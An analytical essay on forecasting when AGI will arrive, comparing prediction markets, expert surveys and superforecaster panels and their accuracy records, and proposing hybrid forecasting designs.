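In September 2026, OpenAI came close enough to announcing AGI to test these rules. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship model. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

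Jawa Pos' *Jensen Huang Sebut AGI Telah Hadir, Nvidia Siapkan 400.000 Cip Baru* (2026), an Indonesian news report, adds that Brockman personally thought AI had already reached that point. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the term very badly defined and said he had been about to describe it as an irrelevant marketing term.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived and congratulated OpenAI. It was his second such declaration in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, according to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that could create an app worth a billion dollars before it faded away. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build another Nvidia. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has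 declared* that financial markets ignored the second declaration.

Neither man's remarks seem to satisfy Kalshi's rule for any company. "We are now in the AGI era" isn't an explicit statement that OpenAI has achieved AGI, and Huang was crediting OpenAI, not claiming that Nvidia had achieved AGI.

The one-sentence rule for OpenAI is harder to apply. At an official briefing, the company's president welcomed journalists to the AGI era, which someone holding Yes could cite. Someone holding No could answer that a journalist had just given him the chance to make a formal declaration and he hadn't taken it. The No holder has the better argument, but the rule doesn't settle the dispute. Polymarket's rules have the same weakness, since news outlets could report such remarks either way. It isn't clear whether either exchange has formally considered the question.

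The contractual trigger Brockman mentioned was in OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies had reportedly defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A formal declaration would have had large legal and financial consequences. Now OpenAI can declare AGI for publicity, and Siegler sees no downside for the company in doing so. The probability of an announcement, and with it these prices, could therefore rise a good deal without any change in what AI can do.

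### Is a crisp definition worth having?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that vague terms such as AGI are still useful. He compares forecasters to hikers who see a mountain rising into the clouds. The hikers can plan for being inside the cloud, for example by bringing ropes, even though nobody will be able to name the step at which they enter it. The concept of being "in the cloud" is most useful when they are far away and least useful in the first wisps of mist, which is roughly where he thinks AI is now.

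Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. He chose this threshold because plans need to have produced results by then. A commenter objected that people will disagree for years about whether AI could take over the world, as they already do about AGI.

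Ord replied that a precise question only moves the difficulty. If a forecaster predicts when AI could do 99% of current remote jobs, the reader still has to work out how that date relates to the one that matters. The forecaster also has to consider the last few jobs, some of which people might reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. Those jobs could delay the predicted date by years while having almost no bearing on the danger.

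*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, makes the opposing case. A colleague of the writer knew of at least five different definitions of "human-level AGI", and forecasters who don't settle on one will be answering slightly different questions. The writer thinks forecasting works best with clear definitions, but concedes that these take a lot of work. Even "the share of labour that AI has automated" is hard to define, because new technology often replaces a job with something else instead of doing the job. Portable music players, for example, gave people another way to hear music without automating concert halls.

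The essay's preferred remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, has proposed. That way, no single badly chosen test can ruin the forecast. However, answering five versions of nearly the same question takes more work and is tedious. On a prediction market, the five versions would also have to share the few interested traders.

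Ord is right about planning. A minister deciding whether to fund a safety institute cares about the danger itself, not whether a robot can build a model car. His argument doesn't work for a market, where somebody has to be paid. It is also weaker for surveys meant to compare forecasters, because a difference between two dates is hard to interpret if each forecaster had a different event in mind, as happened in the 2020 LessWrong thread.

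A precise question can also be about the wrong thing. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve Yes if a system passes all of Metaculus' harder tests but the question's creator still isn't comfortable calling it AGI. In April 2026 the price implied a 76% chance of this. Only a handful of people had traded, so this is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable. The tests could also be too strict if robotics lags far behind everything else.

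### The latest dates

The newest values from the main sources cover more than 70 years:

| Forecast | When people made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | October 2026 | Median September 2027 |
| Kalshi, announcement by any company | June 2026 | 64% before 2029 |
| Metaculus, harder question | October 2026 | Median November 2030 |
| Manifold's copy of the harder question | April 2026 | Average 2036 |
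| AI Impacts, every task | December 2024 | Median 2042 |
| Manifold, *AGI When?* | May 2026 | Average 2046 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April and May 2026 | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April and May 2026 | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | December 2024 | Median 2098 |

Metaculus' medians in July 2026 were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one, so they fell by about one year and two years, respectively, in three months. Astra came out in between and may have contributed, but forecasters don't have to give their reasons.

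For the easier question, the forecast is now partly about systems that already exist. The date that counts is the day a developer first publicly described the system, even if the judges approve it much later. In October, the forecast put a quarter of its probability before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of that probability may come from forecasts that nobody has updated. The rest must come from people who think an existing model will turn out to qualify.

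### Medians that assume AGI arrives

LEAP's 2050 is the only expert median in the table that is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Without that condition, the panel's median is around 2057.

A conditional median is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches half of its total. It can be very misleading when a forecaster expects AGI either soon or not at all. Tom, the researcher from the earlier example, gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 35% chance of arriving before 2040. If he adds another 5% for the rest of the century, his total is 40%, and he reaches half of that, 20%, during 2027. Asked when AGI will arrive if it arrives before 2100, he should answer "2027", though he thinks it probably won't arrive this century.

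The condition makes LEAP's experts look closer to everyone else than they are. AI Impacts counts "never" as an extremely late date, so its 2042 already includes the possibility that the event never happens. Comparing that date with LEAP's 2057 instead of its 2050 increases the gap from 8 years to 15. Adding or removing the condition barely affects Metaculus's date, because its forecasters put less than 2% of their probability beyond 2199.

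### How much comes from the definition, the people and the date?

Comparisons within one source give the best evidence of how much definitions affect the dates. Metaculus' two medians from the same day are a little over three years apart. The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart, but much of that gap probably comes from how the questions prompt people to think.

LEAP's definition should produce a late date because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the slowest one. If 20 occupations each had an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard by 2040, the chance that all 20 would meet it would be 0.9²⁰, or 12%. In practice, progress in one occupation usually means progress in others, so the true figure would be higher, but still below 90%. The definition also limits the cost and requires the system to be on sale, so a company could pass all of Metaculus'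 tests with an expensive prototype years before meeting LEAP's standard.

Who makes the forecast seems to matter less, at least among people who study the question seriously. LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same weeks, and their medians are only three years apart. Metaculus users, however, choose which questions to answer, and people who think AGI is close may be more interested in forecasting it.

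Asking the same question at a different time can easily move the answer by a few years. On Metaculus, the median for the harder question moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to July 2032 that August and October 2032 in July 2026, then back to November 2030 in October 2026. It rose by about two and a half years and then fell by almost two. AI Impacts' survey result of 2042 was already 21 months old when the group published it. Each of its previous two rounds had moved the date earlier, so researchers asked today would probably give a year before 2042.

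These comparisons leave most of the gap between LEAP's 2050 and Metaculus' 2030 unexplained. The condition can't explain it, since removing the condition makes the gap wider. Metaculus' recent drop accounts for about two years, and LEAP's panel might have moved too if anyone had asked it again after September. The rest comes from some combination of how each question defines the event and who answers it. The published data can't separate these two causes, because nobody has put the same question to both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute could easily do this by adding Metaculus' harder question to one of LEAP's monthly surveys. If the panel answered 2031, the definition would explain nearly all of the gap, whereas an answer of 2048 would mean that the two groups really disagree about AI.

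The dates also don't show how trading affects a forecast. Only one market in the table, Manifold's copy of Metaculus' harder question, has the same criteria as a non-market forecast. Its average in April was 2036, four years later than Metaculus' median that summer. But because this compares an average with a median, the two groups may have held almost identical views.

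## Which method has been more accurate?

No one has yet checked traders' and experts' forecasts on the same AGI question against the outcome. The best evidence on accuracy comes from experiments on other subjects, mainly international politics, where researchers could score hundreds of forecasts within months. There is also a short record of AI forecasts, mostly from surveys.

These comparisons mostly use a version of the Brier score that adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no". Crane and Strumpf counted only one of the two errors in their work on the 2024 election, so their scores are half what the same forecasts would get here. A forecast of 70% scores 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18, if the event happens, and 0.7² + 0.7², or 0.98, if it doesn't. Lower is better, the worst possible score is 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. A score of 0.2 is therefore respectable here,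 but on Crane and Strumpf's scale it is not much better than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% gets.

### Markets against stated forecasts

The main experiments come from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the 2011–2015 forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues describe the first large one in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a play-money market with an order book or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. The participants forecast 261 events over two seasons.

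The researchers call the second format a "prediction poll". It is closer to Metaculus than to an opinion poll, because people could update their forecasts and saw their scores.

In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated forecasts. But the stated forecasts won when people worked in teams and the researchers adjusted the average in three ways:

- They gave less weight to old forecasts, which may have missed recent news.
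- They gave more weight to people who had done well on earlier questions.
- They pushed the result away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing.

The third adjustment looks like cheating, but there is a good reason for it. If two people each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew both reasons would usually be more confident than 70%, yet the average is still 70%. A common formula replaces the average p with

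pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is a number above 1 that the researchers estimate from earlier seasons. With a = 2, a 70% forecast becomes 84%, and 50% stays where it is.

Atanasov put the improvement over the market at 10% to 20% in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*. One reason he gives is that people who considered themselves experts on a topic weren't reliably more accurate than those who were modest about their knowledge. This is a problem for markets because they depend on traders knowing when to bet heavily.

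Stated forecasts had their largest advantage over prediction markets at the start of long questions. This may favor them for AGI, since most AGI questions are still near their start. But the winning forecasters could share information with teammates while the traders worked alone, so some of the advantage may come from teamwork rather than from stating a probability.

### Asking the traders what they believed

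A cleaner test is to get both kinds of forecast from the same people. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) did this in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, using 535 volunteers whom the project had randomly assigned to its market. Traders had to state their probability for the event before placing each order. The study covers 113 questions and about 46,000 orders.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
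| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of traders' stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Using only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| Also weighting people by track record | 0.217 |
| Also extremizing | 0.210 |

The track-record weights were severe. The best forecaster could count 10,000 times as much as the worst.

With all three adjustments, the traders' stated beliefs were slightly more accurate than the market price, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. It was like the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 67.6% and giving it 66.3%. A plain average of the adjusted beliefs and the price was significantly more accurate than the price alone, and did better on 85% of the questions. The traders evidently had information that their trades hadn't put into the price.

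The price did best near the end of a question, while the beliefs did best months earlier. Dana and colleagues fitted a line to this pattern. According to the line, if there is no gap between the best offers to buy and sell, the price is more accurate in the last three months and the beliefs are more accurate before that. The wider the gap, the better the beliefs do relative to the price. The line can't reasonably be extended to AGI, because for a contract with 14 years to run it would put the price behind by 2.3 points, which is more than the difference between a perfect forecast and the worst possible one.

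It is still unclear why early prices were less accurate than the beliefs. If the cause were traders' reluctance to tie up their funds, the prices should have been badly calibrated, with events priced at 80%, for example, happening much more often than that. But the beliefs had much the same calibration problems. Their main advantage was that they better separated events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Offers that nobody had accepted didn't explain the difference either. Because the experiment used play money, it is poor evidence about what people would do with their savings.

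Both methods in the tournament also gave events too high a probability early on. When the market price was between 41% and 50% during the first half of a question's run, the event happened only about a quarter of the time. The forecasts of AI benchmarks discussed below show the opposite error.

### Who forecasts matters more than how

*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods in the tournament's last season, for ordinary participants and for superforecasters, whom the project had picked from the top 2% in earlier seasons. By then the market used an automated market maker. The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to give the right answer on every yes-or-no question to get each score.

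| Group | People | Brier score | Probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters, market | 404 | 0.215 | 67% |
| Ordinary forecasters, stated and adjusted | 430 | 0.203 | 68% |
| Superforecasters, market | 122 | 0.173 | 71% |
| Superforecasters, stated and adjusted | 139 | 0.156 | 72% |

Using superforecasters improved accuracy by about 21%. The difference between the two methods was much smaller and could easily be due to luck. Even a simple average of the superforecasters' answers (which scored 0.166) was more accurate than the carefully adjusted forecast of the ordinary teams. Two superforecaster teams, totaling 24 to 28 people, were enough to achieve this.

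The comparison between methods is weaker for superforecasters than for ordinary participants because many superforecasters chose which format to join. Extremizing the superforecasters' market price (moving it closer to 0% or 100%) also improved its score from 0.173 to 0.161, so most of the remaining gap came from overly cautious prices, which are easy to correct.

Stated forecasts were more accurate than prediction markets in 2017 but only tied with them in 2024, probably because the type of market differed. In the tournament's third season, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned people to a market with an order book or one with an automated market maker. The market maker was more accurate, scoring 0.211 to the order book's 0.245 (lower is better). The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and soon after a question opened. Kalshi and Polymarket use order books,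 and many AI contracts have few traders, so this is probably the most useful finding here for anyone designing an AGI market.

Stated forecasts were also a better way to identify skilled forecasters. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 for those who stated probabilities and 0.20 for traders, whose rankings can depend on a single large bet. But superforecasters who had qualified by trading did just as well as other superforecasters once they all stated probabilities.

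### What carries over to AGI timelines

The median question in the tournament lasted 82 days, about one-sixtieth as long as a question about AGI by 2040. The questions were mostly yes-or-no, so they didn't test whether people can spread probability sensibly over decades. The participants were mostly well-educated amateurs. Atanasov says the main gap in the evidence is the lack of a test with thousands of people trading for serious money, and Scientific American cites no such test.

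The adjustments are a bigger problem, because an AGI survey has no record of earlier AGI forecasts to use for weighting. Weighting by track record moved the stated beliefs from less accurate than the market price (0.249 against 0.227) to slightly more accurate. AI Impacts weights its respondents equally, and among ordinary forecasters a simple average was less accurate than the market in all three studies. These experiments are therefore not evidence that a survey of AI researchers is more accurate than a market. They are better evidence for Metaculus, which gives more weight to recent forecasts and shows people their scores. They also give some support to small panels of people with proven records, since the superforecasters' simple average was slightly more accurate than their own market.

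Extremizing may make forecasts worse. LEAP's experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, if it arrives this century. The formula above, with a = 2, turns those into 10% and 90%. This raises the probability that AGI arrives between those years from 50% to 80%, without any new information about AI.

The tournament's method of scoring stated forecasts was also flawed, as noted in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the research consultancy Arb (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). The tournament averaged each person's daily scores over the days a question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed early, and each of those days counted for more.

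Suppose a question can stay open for 100 days, and an event has a 30% chance of happening on day 50 and no chance of happening on any other day. If it happens, a forecaster's average score covers only the first 50 days. If it doesn't, those days make up half the average, and everyone can safely say 0% for the rest. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by saying 46% on each of the first 50 days, rather than the true 30%. Traders had no such incentive. Nobody knows how much this affected the results, but every question of the form "will AGI arrive by this date?" has the same structure. The organiser can remove the incentive by averaging over the question's full planned length, even if the event happens early.

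### Do experts beat good forecasters?

Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* repeats a famous claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by about 30%. technicalities and colleagues found that the underlying study compared the best statistical combination of many amateurs' forecasts with the price in a market where analysts traded, and didn't test superforecasters separately. When both groups traded in markets, the amateurs and the analysts did about equally well. Much of the 30% advantage therefore seems to come from how the researchers combined the forecasts.

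The review found surprisingly few studies that compare experts with good generalist forecasters. Only one study compared a crowd of experts with a crowd of generalists, and the generalists did about 3% better. The reviewers gave only a 40% chance that expertise helps more in machine learning than in other subjects.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were equally accurate overall and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI.

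The AI misses were large. The table gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

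The experts did better on all four, which supports the reviewers' guess. On the Olympiad question, the Brier scores were close, at 1.91 for the superforecasters and 1.67 for the experts, though the experts had thought the result almost four times as likely. A logarithmic score would separate the two groups more clearly.

These four results aren't independent, though, because one surprise (how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025) explains most of the table.

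### Milestones in the surveys of AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys provide a longer record. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about 32 specific milestones as well as high-level machine intelligence, and enough time has passed to check several of the milestone forecasts.

| Milestone | 50% chance by about | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program called Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 |
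| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No robot could do this by then |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | A DeepSeek model reported a near-perfect score on a past paper in 2025 |

The poker date was about right, laundry took longer than expected, and the Putnam result came some 25 years early. The dates are medians, so about half of the milestones should arrive early even if the researchers were perfectly calibrated. A proper test would be to count how many of the 32 arrived before their median, but milestones that haven't arrived can't be counted as late until their dates have passed. People could also disagree about whether many of the milestones have been met. For instance, the poker program Pluribus never entered the World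 Series of Poker.

Still, researchers seem to have been too cautious about text and mathematics and too optimistic about robots. If that pattern holds, a forecast for "every occupation", which includes plenty of manual work, shouldn't move earlier by as much as the Putnam result would suggest.

In LEAP's early results, experts also underestimated AI progress. Their median forecast for 2026 was 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks, but AI systems have already reached 33%. This is one benchmark, and people tend to repeat the worst misses. But LEAP's forecasts are only about a year old, so a long time horizon can't explain this miss.

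### Market prices on AI questions

Markets have a much thinner record on AI, and no published study seems to have scored traders and AI experts on the same benchmarks or model releases. The closest comparison comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI systems as forecasters, which also includes forecasts from superforecasters and the public. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the current price.

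In *The copier line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench did better than the market price they had been shown. By August 2026 ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, most of them AI systems. Among those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price. None did reliably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though the superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest. Without that correction, about 25 of every 500 forecasters with no real advantage would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck.

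This is a point in favour of markets, since superforecasters who could see the price still couldn't clearly improve on it. But the difference was too small to show that the price was more accurate than their forecasts. The questions also range far beyond AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that sports and weather appear frequently in the benchmark. Markets on those subjects have plenty of data and get results within days.

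The contracts on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025 can be scored directly. No announcement came, so Kalshi's price of 24% in early 2025 gets a Brier score of 0.12, and Polymarket's 27% gets 0.15. A forecast of 2% would have scored under 0.001. That doesn't make the prices wrong, since an event with a 24% chance usually doesn't happen. It would take hundreds of such contracts to tell whether traders overestimate the chance of dramatic AI news.

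### Does short-term accuracy carry over?

If people who forecast benchmarks well also forecast AGI well, we could use their records to settle the dispute about timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists investigating this kind of link among the tournament's aims. But only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and none of those was about the arrival of AGI.

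The two groups' results show that overall accuracy can settle little. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the dates both groups gave in 2022 for an AI that could do roughly what Metaculus' harder question requires. The difference is that this AI had to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of assembling a model car.

| Group | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 |
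| Experts | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 |

The groups tied on the questions that resolved, yet their medians are 14 years apart, so overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer either date. Accuracy on the AI questions alone favours the experts, and probably supports a date earlier than 2046, because even the experts underestimated progress. Using only the AI questions seems better, because AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks past performance in the same broad domain first among the signs of a good forecaster, ahead of intelligence and expertise in the subject.

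Skill at forecasting benchmark scores may not carry over to forecasting when AGI will arrive. Forecasting MMLU scores three years ahead means judging how fast models are improving. Forecasting when AI could do every job also means judging how much of each job benchmarks don't measure, and whether investment will continue. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit such subjects badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

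Skilled forecasters can also contradict themselves about the distant future. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely it was that world economic output would, in some year, be more than 15% above its previous peak. One question was about transformative AI by 2070, which the survey defined as exactly this event, and another was about the event by 2100.

| Group | By 2070 | By 2100 |
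|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| Experts on the subject | 15% | 5% |

As in a deadline series, the later probability can't be lower than the earlier one. These are medians, but they would have been consistent if every forecaster had been. The answers were probably inconsistent because the words "transformative AI" made people think of AI, while the plain question about output made them think of economic history. The institute didn't reward accuracy in this survey, so people may have taken less care than in the tournament. Even so, these are some of the best forecasters available, and their answers showed the same kind of inconsistency as the prices of Manifold's thinly traded deadline contracts.

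Changes in a forecast provide another, weaker test of accuracy. A well-calibrated forecaster should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, except that each year without the event should push the date slightly later. AI Impacts' median for high-level machine intelligence has instead moved earlier in every round, from 2061 to 2042. According to Hadshar, Metaculus had medians in October 2022 of 2028 for its easier AGI question and 2040 for its harder one. Four years later, the first had barely changed, to September 2027, while the second had moved about a decade earlier, to November 2030. These changes suggest that most people in 2022 underestimated the pace of progress, though the stability of the easier question's date doesn't show that it is right.

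### Which timeline questions have resolved?

None of the main AGI questions has resolved Yes, and until one does, the record will be biased in favor of people who expect AGI late. A question about AGI by 2025 can resolve No when that year ends, while one about AGI by 2050 could resolve Yes at any time but can't resolve No for decades.

The deadlines that have passed so far are almost useless for choosing between forecasters, because a single year can reverse their ranking. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance each year and another gives it 1%. In every year without AGI, the first scores 0.02 and the second 0.0002 (lower is better), so after three such years the second has a far better record. If AGI arrives in the fourth year, the first scores 1.62 and the second 1.96, which puts the first ahead over the whole period.

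Timeline questions about narrower abilities, such as when AI would win the Olympiad gold medal or match the best human forecasters, resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026, less than a year after publishing that post, the institute claimed that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench.

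If the claim is right, Cowen was right and Silver was wrong by about a decade. But Dominus disputes how much it shows, because a system can score well on market questions by copying the market price. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to earlier claims of this kind in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, as does anyone selling an AI forecaster. People still disagree about whether the event has happened, even though the question had a public leaderboard, numerical scores and a horizon of only a year or two.

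## Can the two methods be combined?

Surveys collect whole distributions but give experts little reason to be careful about distant dates. Markets reward accuracy, but mostly on questions that settle soon. Several designs are meant to combine both advantages, but people have hardly used them to forecast AI.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Use on AI questions by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traders state a distribution with each order | Prices leave out most of what traders believe | Apparently none |
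| Markets price near-term indicators, and experts link them to AGI | AGI contracts settle too late | Both halves exist, but apparently nobody has joined them |
| A market on a panel's future answer | AGI contracts settle too late and need a judge | A small play-money market about AI risk |
| Each year's market pays the next year's price | Traders have to tie up money for many years | Apparently none |
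| A market pays out on a later trader's report | Nobody can check the outcome in time | Apparently none |

### Stating a distribution with each order

Under this design, someone buying "AGI before 2030" would also enter the dates by which they think AGI has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving, and the probability that it never arrives. If the contract fell to 25 cents and both Ana and Tom bought it, the operator could see that Ana expects AGI in the early 2030s while Tom doubts it will come at all.

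The best evidence for combining the two methods is the 2019 finding that averaging traders' stated beliefs with the market price gave more accurate forecasts than the price alone. But those traders gave one probability for an event that was usually months away, and giving a distribution over decades takes more work.

Traders earn nothing for the accuracy of the forecasts they state. Someone who plans to keep buying at 30 cents has a good reason not to reveal that they would pay 45. The market operator could remove much of the reason to lie by publishing only the average forecast, after a delay, but this wouldn't give traders a reason to think harder about their forecasts.

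The alternative is to let traders bet on a whole probability curve, as in Paradigm's design. White first works through a version with a finite list of outcomes, which he treats as a teaching aid because other market makers already handle such lists. That version may be more useful for AGI, because the list can include "later or never", which a bell curve can't, and the market maker can always pay what it owes without limiting how confident traders can be.

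By mid-2026 a developer was building a simplified version of Paradigm's design and planned to try it first on the price of a cryptocurrency, on a test network. Each trader stakes money on a bell curve and receives

stake × (height of their curve at the outcome) / (height of the market's curve there).

Traders who want the highest average profit should exaggerate their beliefs, not report them truthfully as the proposal claims. Suppose there are only two outcomes, AGI before 2040 or not, and the market puts 50% on the first while a trader believes 60%. An honest report pays $1.20 per dollar if AGI arrives before 2040 and 80 cents if it doesn't, an average of $1.04. Claiming 100% pays $2 or nothing, an average of $1.20. The developer plans to charge more for narrower curves, which might offset some of this advantage.

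### Near-term indicators and conditional forecasts

The two methods can be combined by having traders forecast a result that will be known within a year or two and asking experts how each possible result would change their timeline. For example, traders could forecast the time horizon published by the research group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete about half the time. In February 2026, traders on the Manifold page *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* gave a 72% chance that this time horizon would exceed 40 hours that year.

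Suppose an expert fills in the first two columns of numbers below. If m is the market's probability, the combined forecast is m times the first number plus (1 − m) times the second.

| AGI arrives by the end of | If the horizon exceeds 40 hours | If it doesn't | Combined, market at 72% | Combined, market at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 10% | 24% | 18% |
| 2035 | 60% | 35% | 53% | 45% |
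| 2045 | 80% | 65% | 76% | 71% |

With the market at 72%, the expert's probability for 2035 is 0.72 × 60% + 0.28 × 35%, or 53%. If the market falls to 40%, the expert's median moves from mid-2035 to late 2037 (assuming the probability rises evenly between the dates shown). The expert doesn't have to trade or answer another survey, and the traders get their money soon after the end of the year.

An indicator is worth trading only if the experts' two answers differ. Here the answers for 2035 are 25 points apart, so a 32-point fall in the market price lowers the forecast by eight points. If they were two points apart, the same fall would lower it by less than one point.

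The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* is the closest test of the experts' half of a combined method. It concerns Active Site's randomised trial of whether language models help people do laboratory work. Forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. When they saw the trial's results, most slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028. So forecasters can estimate what a result would imply about a larger risk, and they revise their forecasts when results arrive. It is still unknown whether they would double their estimate after a fivefold result.

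The design rewards accuracy only on the indicator. The conditional probabilities, which contain all the information about AGI, are still ordinary survey answers that nobody can score for decades. Even then, organisers can score only the answer that was conditional on what actually happened.

Good indicators are also hard to find. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the answer to a question about a 40-hour horizon may depend on the judge's opinion. Asterisk criticises Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI model because they settle on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. An expert could reasonably say that next week's Arena ranking wouldn't change their timeline.

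Using several indicators at once would help, but ten yes-or-no indicators have 1,024 possible combinations of results, and no expert will give a timeline for each. A combinatorial market links many questions, so traders can bet on one event on the condition that another happens. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) describes each trade as an edit to the shared probabilities. A Bayesian network stores only the direct links between questions. If each of the ten indicators depended directly only on the one before it, 19 numbers would be enough to calculate the probabilities of all 1,024 combinations.

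Such a market could include the link to AGI, but a bet on that link would take as long to settle as any other AGI contract, so leaving it to experts seems more sensible. Metaculus has tried conditional questions, but Asterisk reports that the intended readers haven't adopted them and that forecasters face serious technical barriers.

### Betting on what a panel will say

A contract could pay $1 if LEAP's median date for AGI in a 2027 survey is earlier than 2045. It would settle within months of the survey, and the judge would only have to look up a number.

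People can forecast other people's judgements fairly well. In *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, a small crowd predicted how a trusted researcher would judge claims about the Industrial Revolution, such as whether Britain's laws had favoured industry more than continental Europe's. The write-up describes their predictions as very successful. The researcher evaluated only a random sample of the claims, according to *Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. The same method is useful for AI forecasts. Traders could price 20 questions while the panel answered two drawn at random. The traders would have a reason to take care over all 20, since any of them might be drawn.

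But the researcher investigated each claim before judging it, so predicting her conclusion partly meant predicting what evidence she would find. A panel asked next year to forecast when AGI will arrive will have seen another year of news, but it still won't know the answer.

Traders have already combined the two methods by betting on the result of an expert survey about AI. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) lets traders bet on whether the median answer in the next AI Impacts survey will be above 5%. In May 2026 the price was 69%, after 49 people had traded about 3,300 mana, or roughly $33 at 100 mana to the dollar.

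Traders argued even over a question whose answer a judge could look up. Some bought No because the 2023 survey, published in January 2024, had a median of exactly 5%. The question's creator then ruled that the 2024 survey would count. Another trader asked which wording of the survey question would count, since one wording had a median of 5% and a similar one had a median of 10%. Because AI Impacts had collected the 2024 answers about 17 months earlier, anyone there with access to the data could have known the result while others were still betting.

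Real-money traders will also bet on a panel's opinion. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets the Doomsday Clock each year, and the contract *Will the Doomsday Clock move closer to midnight* attracted $85,000 of trading from 570 people, slightly more than Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI in 2026.

Like reciprocal scoring, the contract rewards people for predicting the panel's opinion, even when they are sure the panel is wrong. Panelists might also move their forecasts towards the price, which would make the price a better predictor of the panel's forecasts without making either more accurate about AGI.

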